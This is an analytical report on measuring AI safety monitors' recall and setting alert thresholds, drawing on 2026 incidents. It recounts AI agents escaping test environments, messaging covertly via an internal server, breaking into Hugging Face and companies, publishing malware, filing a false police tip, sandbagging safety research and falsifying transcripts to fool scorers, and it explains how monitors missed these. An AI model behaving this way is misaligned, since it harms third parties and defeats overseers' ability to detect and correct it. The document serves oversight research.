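Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in one day's traffic, and the second stage of its system surfaced four. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 28% to over 99%. If Anthropic had planted 50 and the system had surfaced 40, the interval would have been 66% to 90%.

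The later stages need this kind of test because they discard so many alerts. In April, the second stage removed 95% of the fuller monitor's alerts. The monitor flagged two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrated on the routes to catastrophe that most worried Anthropic. A test of the first stage alone would have counted both as successes. Anthropic also changed the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, so the results of a single test would soon have been out of date. A team could keep its results current by planting a few cases every week.

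The planted cases must go through the same sampling as real traffic. Suppose the later stages surface 80% of the bad transcripts they receive. If traffic is sampled at 0.2% and an act leaves evidence in only one exchange, overall recall is 0.2% × 80%, or one act in 625. A team that planted its cases after the sampling step would report recall of 80%.

Planting may also keep reviewers attentive, because reviewers who know that some transcripts are planted have a reason to keep looking. Anthropic found that employees who had to approve an agent's commands became less careful, probably because almost none of the commands were malicious. The team should label the planted cases in its own records so that it doesn't count them as real incidents in published figures.

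The main limitation of planting misbehaviour to test a monitor is that somebody has to think of the cases. If the planted runs are realistic, high recall on planted password theft is good evidence that the monitor will catch real password theft, but much weaker evidence that it will catch a behaviour nobody has imagined. The closest test for a first occurrence is to leave whole kinds of misbehaviour out of the monitor's development and then plant them.

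### Auditing unflagged transcripts

A random audit can find misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. People read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag. The team then estimates how many cases the monitor missed by multiplying the share of sampled transcripts that contain misbehaviour by the total number of unflagged transcripts.

But the sample has to be very large when misses are rare. If one unflagged transcript in 100,000 contains misbehaviour, an audit needs about 300,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 50 transcripts a week, that would take about 115 years. Estimating the rate roughly, from about ten missed cases, would require about a million transcripts.

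Small audits can reveal common failures in a monitor, but they cannot show that it catches rare acts. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests, choosing a substantial minority of them without using a model's scores, for example by random sampling. They saw few important misses. If they read 300 transcripts, including 100 chosen at random, finding no misses among those 100 would be consistent with misses in up to 3% of all transcripts.

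Auditors can save effort by reading more of the transcripts that scored just below the alert threshold. Suppose a monitor leaves 10 million transcripts unflagged. Reviewers read 2,000 of the 100,000 with the highest scores and find four missed cases, which implies about 200 in that group. They also read 1,000 of the other 9.9 million and find none, but at 95% confidence that group could still contain up to 29,700 missed cases. The extra reading near the threshold finds misbehaviour that the monitor scored fairly high but did not flag. A new kind of misbehaviour may score very low and fall in the larger group, where the audit is least likely to find it.

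A second language model could read all 300,000 transcripts and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. This makes a large audit practical, but the audit will miss anything the second model can't recognise. Reviewers make mistakes too, so some transcripts should go to two reviewers who don't know each other's verdicts.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

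Two detectors that read the same transcripts can play the same roles. Let n₁ be the number of confirmed cases from detector A, n₂ the number from detector B, and m the number that both caught. If the detectors are independent, A's share of B's cases (m/n₂) should be about the same as its share of all N cases (n₁/N). Rearranging gives

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose detector A finds 60 cases, detector B finds 40, and 30 appear in both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. The detectors found 60 + 40 − 30 = 70 different cases, so they missed about ten. Estimated recall is 75% for A and 50% for B. When there are few cases, Douglas Chapman's version of the formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, is less biased, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases each detector found and m is the number found by both. It also gives about 80 here and, unlike the simpler formula, doesn't divide by zero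 when the lists have no cases in common.

The calculation requires no planted cases and little extra reading, because people need to check only the alerts. But it assumes that the two monitors detect cases independently, which is doubtful when both read the same text. In the next example, half of the 200 cases are obvious and half are subtle, and the monitors are independent within each group.

| | Cases | A catches | B catches | Both catch |
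|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 90 | 73 |

The formula gives 100 × 90 / 73, or about 123 cases. The detectors found 117, so the team would conclude that they had missed about six, when they had actually missed 83. If neither detector could catch any of the subtle cases, the formula would leave those cases out of its estimate.

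OpenAI's comparison with employee reports is an extreme example. Everything employees found is also on the monitor's list, so if employees are detector B, m equals n₂ and the formula gives N = n₁. The monitor would appear to have missed nothing, however many cases employees had reported.

OpenAI checks each run with several monitors, including older models, so it could compare their alerts in this way. Using different models also reduces the risk that a scheming model goes unreported because its monitor is a copy of itself. But an older language model reading the same transcript probably misses many of the same things. It would be better to compare a language model's alerts with those from a detector that uses different information, such as records of network connections or file changes.

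Detectors can also be too complementary. If detector A monitors only the model's reasoning and detector B monitors only network traffic, each may catch mostly what the other misses. Their lists then overlap less than independence implies, and the formula overestimates the total. For a safety team, this is usually less harmful than an underestimate. Two similar monitors tend to produce an underestimate, so their capture–recapture estimate is best treated as a lower bound.

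### One act or several

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the August 2026 risk report, argues that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't need to catch every harmful act. A model that tried to cause harm would probably try several times, and many of the attempts would fall within monitored traffic. The monitors would then probably detect at least one, and staff could limit the damage. With an overall recall of 20% per attempt, the chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts is 89%.

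The chance of catching the first attempt is still only 20%. On average, the monitor would first catch the model on its fifth attempt.

In April, Anthropic supported the claim about repeated attempts with a calculation. If a model with many opportunities to attack chooses its attack rate to make exactly one attack as likely as possible, it has a 37% chance of attacking exactly once and a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice. But more than half of that 63% is the chance that it never attacks. Among models that do attack, 58% attack exactly once.

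Repeat attacks are more likely at higher attack rates. If models make three attacks each on average, 84% of those that attack at all do so more than once. Anthropic reasonably doubts that a model could control its rate precisely enough to stay near one attack. It makes an exception for attacks that change the model's weights or prompts to discourage later attacks, and relies on the argument from repetition only for harm that it can reverse.

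## How first occurrences were found in 2026

Monitor alerts revealed few of the serious AI incidents of 2026. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching stored transcripts, mostly months after the events, and started searching only because OpenAI had reported an incident of its own.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet.

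The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message, asking for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, one team saw the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Responders to a security alert traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
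| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders to a second alert found the server compromised and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| 11 July | Got into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI computing cluster | A third alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

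The security tool's 27 June alert was correct and came two weeks before the break-in, so it would count as a success in a test of the tool. Responders also found the message board. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after being broken into. Nine days after its models first got in, OpenAI therefore learned what they had done, partly because Hugging Face had kept good records.

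The date of the first occurrence depends on how severe an incident must be to count. On 13 May, 59 days before the break-in, an agent in a training run used somebody's leaked Hugging Face token to look for a file. If that counts, the misuse of Hugging Face credentials began that day, and the break-in was an escalation.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they mainly covered internal coding, not research tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one called the attack "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI has since used the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour, so the result is better evidence that the system would catch a repeat than that it would catch a first occurrence.

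Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in. Counting each run separately gives about 700 cases of misbehaviour, but these would make a poor test set because they share one cause.

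Wijk and colleagues also found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The passages were meant to fool the automated scorer, and there was no sign that they were meant to fool people. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record. Either way, anyone who searches stored transcripts should check some of them against a log the agent cannot edit.

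### Anthropic's search in July

OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking evaluations on 23 July and by the end of the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

In all of these evaluations, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The runs took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, and most of the trouble began when the intended route failed:

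- Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the simulated target without finding the flag. It then looked further afield and found a real company with almost the same name.
- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a company's systems.
- Claude Mythos 5 read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It published a malicious package under that name.
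- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the incident that Anthropic discovered later, accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so did not work. It then used a password it had found to take over a stranger's machine.

Anthropic had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment to contain the models. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. PyPI's security systems flagged the Mythos 5 package as malware and removed it within an hour, but nobody traced it back to an AI evaluation.

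Anthropic took about a day to find three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to four months, so the evidence can't have been very subtle. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and published its package at about action 1,400. Someone monitoring its network access live would have had plenty of time to stop it.

### What a search for a known pattern can find

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic discovered that its July search of 141,006 runs had missed the set containing the Opus 4.6 incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in 1.3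 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed.

The filter made Claude's review practical. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, reviewing all 481 million would produce 481,000 false alarms, compared with 9,200 if it reviewed only the transcripts the filter selected.

The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check, but this result is consistent with a recall as low as 47%. At that recall, the search could have missed up to four more incidents of the same kind. The four known incidents had also prompted the search, so its recall on less familiar ones could be lower.

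The first-stage filter discarded any transcript in which the agent never contacted a public address, before anyone judged the behaviour. The search could therefore miss an agent that invented a test result or quietly spoiled an experiment. It is good evidence that Anthropic's models had rarely broken into outside systems in the runs it covered, but it provides hardly any evidence about misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment.

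The search also had a severity cut-off. In October 2026, Anthropic reported fairly minor unintended actions that also took place on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, so these cases are consistent with its September statement that it had found nothing else as severe. But they show why anyone running such a search should publish the results at more than one cut-off.

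In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

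In July, Anthropic judged its first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had ruled out internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

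By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration error.

Much of the evidence came from replays, in which researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something in it and let the model continue. They also showed individual tool results to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence of real systems in only 1% of its actions.

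Researchers added signs that the package registry was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, much as before. When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A false belief that everything was simulated therefore does not fully explain the model's behaviour.

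The encouraging result for the internal research model also looked weaker when researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company. It backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck. This is a good reason not to judge a model's tendencies from a single transcript, whether the model behaved well or badly.

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It acted against the company's site in 69% of replays from the incident. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading data. A firmer instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

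Tools that interpret a model's activations suggested that Mythos 5 might have had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to grade the replays, and as of September it had not yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

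A detector that looks for acts would count the break-ins under either explanation, though the explanation affects where to use the detector. If the only fault were an open network connection, Anthropic could close it and worry less about the models. But biased reasoning can also occur in ordinary coding tasks, so monitors need to cover those too.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

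Anthropic ran several existing monitors on the first three incidents. The percentages in the table are shares of actions or turns, not of incidents.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking by customers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Reasoning-based monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged after the model described the harm |

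The hacking classifiers would have blocked all three runs, but only because they flag hacking in general. With the full prompt included, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done anything wrong. In a hacking evaluation they would flag nearly every run, so their precision would be close to the base rate. Anthropic leaves them off in these evaluations for that reason.

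The reasoning-based monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor classified the attack as permitted on that basis. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the monitor's input, leaving only actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

Always removing the reasoning from the monitor's input would cause it to miss other incidents. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions or tool results, and raised an alert only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A team could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate an alert from either version. That would have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms.

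The rule for combining flags also matters. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, so flagging 1% of them would mean roughly 19 flags. Reviewing every run with at least one flag could have caught the incident, but it might also mean reviewing nearly every long harmless run.

After these incidents, and partly in response to them, Anthropic built live monitors, which reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. The monitors detect attempts to break out of a test environment and any unexpected internet access. The internet check is probably the most useful for unfamiliar misbehaviour, because it does not depend on why the model went online or what it wrote about doing so. Because Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it built the monitors, their success does not show that they would have caught the first one.

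### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's scope.

After the incidents, it built simulations with these features. An automated auditor simulated the environment and tried to provoke misbehaviour. The second column shows how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. The third column shows how often each model tried to leave its test environment during coding and data tasks unrelated to hacking.

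| Model | Severe harm in a hacking exercise | Attempted escape in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in both tests, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often.

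These rates are far too high for the earlier audits to have missed the behaviour by chance. At a rate of 21%, the lowest among the models involved in the incidents, there would be a less than 1% chance of not seeing the behaviour in 20 runs of the hacking exercise. More runs of the old tests would not have helped much, because those tests lacked the situation in which the behaviour occurred. In the terms of Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, the right prompts had a high elicitation probability, but nobody had included them.

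The rates are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur in real use, because the auditor was searching for misbehaviour and nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 correctly treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

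The rates also don't show whether newer models are safer. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the configuration error behind Anthropic's four incidents cannot explain this one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models recognise the test. If the models do recognise it, the lower rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may not hold in real use.

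Impossible tasks may be a more practical warning sign. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI worked this out afterwards, but a developer can list its unsolved tasks beforehand without predicting what an agent will do when stuck. Monitoring runs on those tasks more closely would take little extra work. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable.

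### Warnings that people dismissed

Anthropic's reviewers had dismissed some correct flags on flawed training environments. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to decide on every flag.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic suspects the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents but has not established this.

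Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, a subtle warning because the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less aligned.

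The two errors need different remedies. Anthropic could have settled the difference between the two versions with more test runs or with scenarios closer to the later incidents. For dismissed flags, a team can have a second person review a random sample without seeing the first verdict. The detector's recall should account for reviewers' errors. If a monitor catches 90% of the flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of its correct flags, only 72% get fixed. OpenAI's dismissal on 27 June was different, because responders accepted that the alert was real but underestimated its importance.

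### An early catch and a hidden decline

In February, Anthropic caught Claude Mythos Preview reward hacking soon after the behaviour began, and discarded three days of training as a result. The version saved before those three days had not learned the behaviour, so it must have started during them. The model was writing notes to a reviewer who did not exist, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty.

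Anthropic had been developing monitoring tools for reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the notes were a new form of a behaviour it already expected. They were also visible in the model's code and replies. Finding them is good evidence that close monitoring of training can work, but an unexpected behaviour with less obvious signs would be harder to find.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a behaviour with almost no visible signs. Staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, but about 10% when it was described as safety research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the behaviour began with GPT-6 Astra.

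OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the decline. In a single transcript, it looks like an honest failure at a difficult task. It becomes clear only when someone compares results on many tasks under both descriptions. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10%, a tester would need about 490 independent items under each description. A team could run this comparison for every new version, but it would first have to guess which kinds of work the model might neglect. At OpenAI, people who used the model provided that guess. The gap between the two descriptions had grown during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

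### How long discovery took

The table gives the time from the first known act until somebody recognised what had happened. The delay is approximate where only the month is known.

| Case | First known act | What led to the discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking by Mythos Preview in training | February | Odd notes and disclaimers in the model's work | At most three days of training |
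| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models | 11 July | A security alert about other activity, then a comparison of stolen credentials | 9 days |
| Internet access through OpenAI's Artifactory server | 26 May | One team noticed within days, but incident leaders did not understand its significance until July | Days to weeks |
| False police tip by Haiku 4.5 | July | Anthropic's investigation of unintended actions | About two months, including the time to report it |
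| Break-ins by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the internal research model | April or later | A search after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to four months |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | Collecting transcripts for an outside review | About seven months |
| Underperformance by GPT-6 Astra | During training | Staff noticed abandoned solutions | Unclear |

This table omits first occurrences that nobody has found, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table shows. The bias is strongest for recent months. If a model misbehaved in October 2026 and the misbehaviour takes as long to discover as the Opus 4.6 break-in did, it will not be found until around May 2027.

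## Setting the alert threshold and the trade-offs within reach

Finding a first occurrence sooner usually means accepting more false alarms. How many a team should accept depends on what it does with an alert, because re-reading a transcript is far less disruptive than stopping an agent in the middle of its work.

### When an alert is worth acting on

Mueller and Rauh built a cost model for a government that decides each month where to intervene. Suppose a country has probability q of an onset. An intervention costs I, works with probability p, and avoids damage D if it works. Without an intervention, the expected damage is qD. With one, the expected damage is q(1 − p)D, but the government pays I whether or not a war was coming. Acting is therefore cheaper when

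I + q(1 − p)D < qD

which simplifies to

q > I/(pD)

If I is larger than pD, acting never pays, even when an onset is certain.

In one example, an intervention costs $1 billion a month and a conflict does $100 billion of damage. If one intervention in four works, the alert threshold is a conflict probability of 1/(0.25 × 100), or 4%. If only one in 20 works, the threshold is 20%.

Mueller and Rauh found their cut-offs differently, by calculating the total cost of each option on their forecasts for 2005 to 2020. The lowest totals came at 4.7% and about 20%. The formula gives the right cut-off only if a forecast of 4% means a 4% risk, so the close match suggests that the forecasts were fairly well calibrated in this range. But most of the onsets were relapses, so the match is little evidence of calibration after ten quiet years.

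A conflict breaks out after only about 3% of peaceful months, so intervening everywhere would fail the 4% test. With the 4.7% cut-off, the government would have intervened about 25 times a month and saved about $13 trillion over the whole period. A conflict would have broken out in 16% of those cases. With the less effective intervention, it would have intervened about ten times a month and saved about $1 trillion.

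The 16% is the precision of all the alerts together, while the 4.7% is the probability that the least certain alert is correct. A team that lowered its threshold until overall precision fell to 4% would go too far, because the last alerts it added would have well below a 4% chance of being correct.

In the example, every onset does the same damage, but Mueller and Rauh point out that preventing a first outbreak can also keep a country out of repeated cycles of violence. Similarly, suppose an AI agent's spell of misbehaviour would last ten weeks and do $10,000 of damage a week. Ending it after the first week avoids $90,000 of damage, while ending it after the ninth avoids $10,000. All else equal, the threshold for a deployment with a clean record should be a ninth of the threshold for one near the end of a known episode.

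### Three responses to one alert

The table applies the rule to an invented case in which a successful response prevents $10,000 of damage. A response can fail because the reader does not recognise the misbehaviour or because the harm is already done. The cost of automated re-reading includes the occasional human check needed when the second model agrees with the first.

| Response | Cost | Chance it works | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the three above |
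|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated re-reading | $0.10 | 40% | 0.0025% | 0.0025% |
| Human review | $25 | 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Stopping the run | $900 | 90% | 10% | 22% |

The last two columns differ because a response can be better than doing nothing but worse than a cheaper response. At a probability of 15%, stopping the run avoids more damage than it costs, but human review has a larger net benefit.

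Suppose 3% of a detector's alerts are real. Reviewing 100 alerts costs $2,500 and avoids $15,000 of damage on average. Stopping all 100 runs costs $90,000 and avoids $27,000. The alerts are reliable enough to justify a review but not to justify stopping runs. For this reason, Naagarajan and Streif recommend their anomaly detector only for ranking runs. They also warn that someone could use such a detector to quietly drop failing runs instead of escalating them, so the alerts should stay in the audit trail.

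The rule uses a probability, so a team first has to correct a classifier's score for the base rate. In this example, the earlier score of 0.9, which corrected to a probability of 0.9%, would justify a human review, but a team that treated the score as a 90% probability would stop the run.

Stopping a model does less harm in some settings than in others. Ending an evaluation early wastes some computing time, whereas stopping a customer's agent may leave a database half changed. A low threshold is therefore reasonable for the classifier that Anthropic uses to stop escape attempts in its test environments. Stopping a model during training carries an additional risk, because the model could learn to evade whatever stops it. Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in training to avoid giving the model that incentive.

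A team can also block a single action instead of ending the run. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, replaces most permission requests with a classifier. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action. If these errors were independent, ending the run at the first block would cut short about 55% of harmless runs with 200 checked actions. In auto mode, the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block.

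### How much reviewers can read

The cost rule treats each alert separately, but the same few people have to read them all. At 15 minutes each, one reviewer can read about 150 alerts in a working week. If 1,500 alerts pass the 0.5% threshold, nine in ten go unread, and the effective threshold is the probability of the 150th-ranked alert.

Reviewers can also get worse at judging alerts as they read more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and approved or refused the agent's commands. At one point in each session, the research vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053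 commands (89%).

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers were also not working on their own code, so real users may be more careful. In normal use, people approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those are probably harmless. They reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay attention to some questions, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

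Fatigue lowers p in the cost rule. If tired reviewers recognise 15% of real cases instead of 50%, the threshold for review in the example rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. Sending reviewers more alerts can also reduce the number of real cases they find. Suppose they get 200 alerts, ten of them real, and recognise five. A lower threshold gives them 600 alerts, 15 of them real. If the extra work reduces their recognition rate to 15%, they find only about two.

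People who review alerts expect to find misbehaviour, and the alerts don't hold up their own work, so they may tire less than the testers did. They still make mistakes, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct flags on training environments. A team can measure how the number of alerts affects reviewers by planting known cases and varying that number, then set the weekly limit where reviewers find the most cases.

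### Two stages of review

A first stage that uses little compute can discard most harmless runs before a more thorough second stage checks the rest. If 100 of 100 million runs contain misbehaviour, a first stage with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 95 bad runs and about two million harmless ones. Its precision is about one in 21,000.

Stage two has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. If the two stages make independent errors, the second stage keeps 85.5 of the 95 bad runs on average and about 2,000 of the two million harmless ones. Overall recall is about 86% and precision is 4.1%, which is good enough for human review in the earlier example but not for stopping runs.

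This calculation relies on a weak assumption, that the two stages raise false alarms independently. If the first stage flags a harmless run, the second is likely to flag it too. The table shows the effect of stage two also flagging more of stage one's false alarms, with its recall unchanged.

| Share of stage-one false alarms that survive | False alerts | Precision | Reading time at 15 minutes each |
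|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 2,000 | 4.1% | 520 hours |
| 1% | 20,000 | 0.4% | 5,000 hours |
| 5% | 100,000 | 0.09% | 25,000 hours |

The last row shows the worst case for a second stage with an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%. Such a detector would raise 100,000 false alarms if it checked all 100 million runs, and in this case all of them fall on runs that stage one also flagged. Stage one then saves computing time but does not improve precision.

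Auto mode's figures suggest that a survival rate of 5% is realistic. Its classifier also has two stages, a quick yes-or-no check and then careful reasoning about anything the check flags. The first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together wrongly block 0.4%, so about one false alarm in 20 survives the second stage. Anthropic does not give the second stage's false-positive rate on all actions, so these figures do not show how correlated the two stages' errors are. But the stages read the same text and differ only in their final instruction, so they probably share many errors. A team should therefore measure the second stage's false-positive rate on cases the first stage has flagged, rather than on ordinary traffic.

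The overlap has much less effect on recall. If stage one catches 95 of the 100 bad runs and stage two would catch 90, both flag between 85 and 90, depending on how their errors overlap. Adding the second stage still lowers recall. In auto mode, it raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

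Shared errors hurt recall more when a team adds a second detector to catch what the first one missed. In the experiment with paid testers, people refused 137 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 it allowed (5%). If the errors had been independent, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Blocking every command that either the classifier or the person rejected would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

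Giving the stages different information should reduce the overlap. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

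In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has tried to correct this with different instructions, but every fix did more harm than good. A second stage that is given the same request may well make the same mistake.

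### Repeated acts

As calculated earlier, a monitor with 20% recall per act has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten acts, but only a 20% chance of catching the first. The value of catching a later act depends on which acts do the damage. The table assumes that the model would commit all ten acts if it were not caught, and that the team stops it at the first catch.

| Where the damage lies | Avoided by a monitor that reads afterwards | Avoided by a monitor that blocks the act |
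|---|---|---|
| Equally in all ten acts | 55% | 64% |
| Entirely in the first act | 0% | 20% |

Even a weak monitor is worth having when damage builds up slowly, because it gets many chances to detect the behaviour, but a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards cannot prevent an irreversible first act. Inside Anthropic, an agent once tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Detecting them afterwards would not have restored the jobs.

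The 89% also holds only if misses are independent. Suppose a monitor catches 40% of acts of one kind and none of another, and the two kinds are equally common. Its average recall is 20%, but its chance of catching at least one of ten acts of the same kind is about 50%, not 89%. More repetition would not help, because the monitor never detects the second kind.

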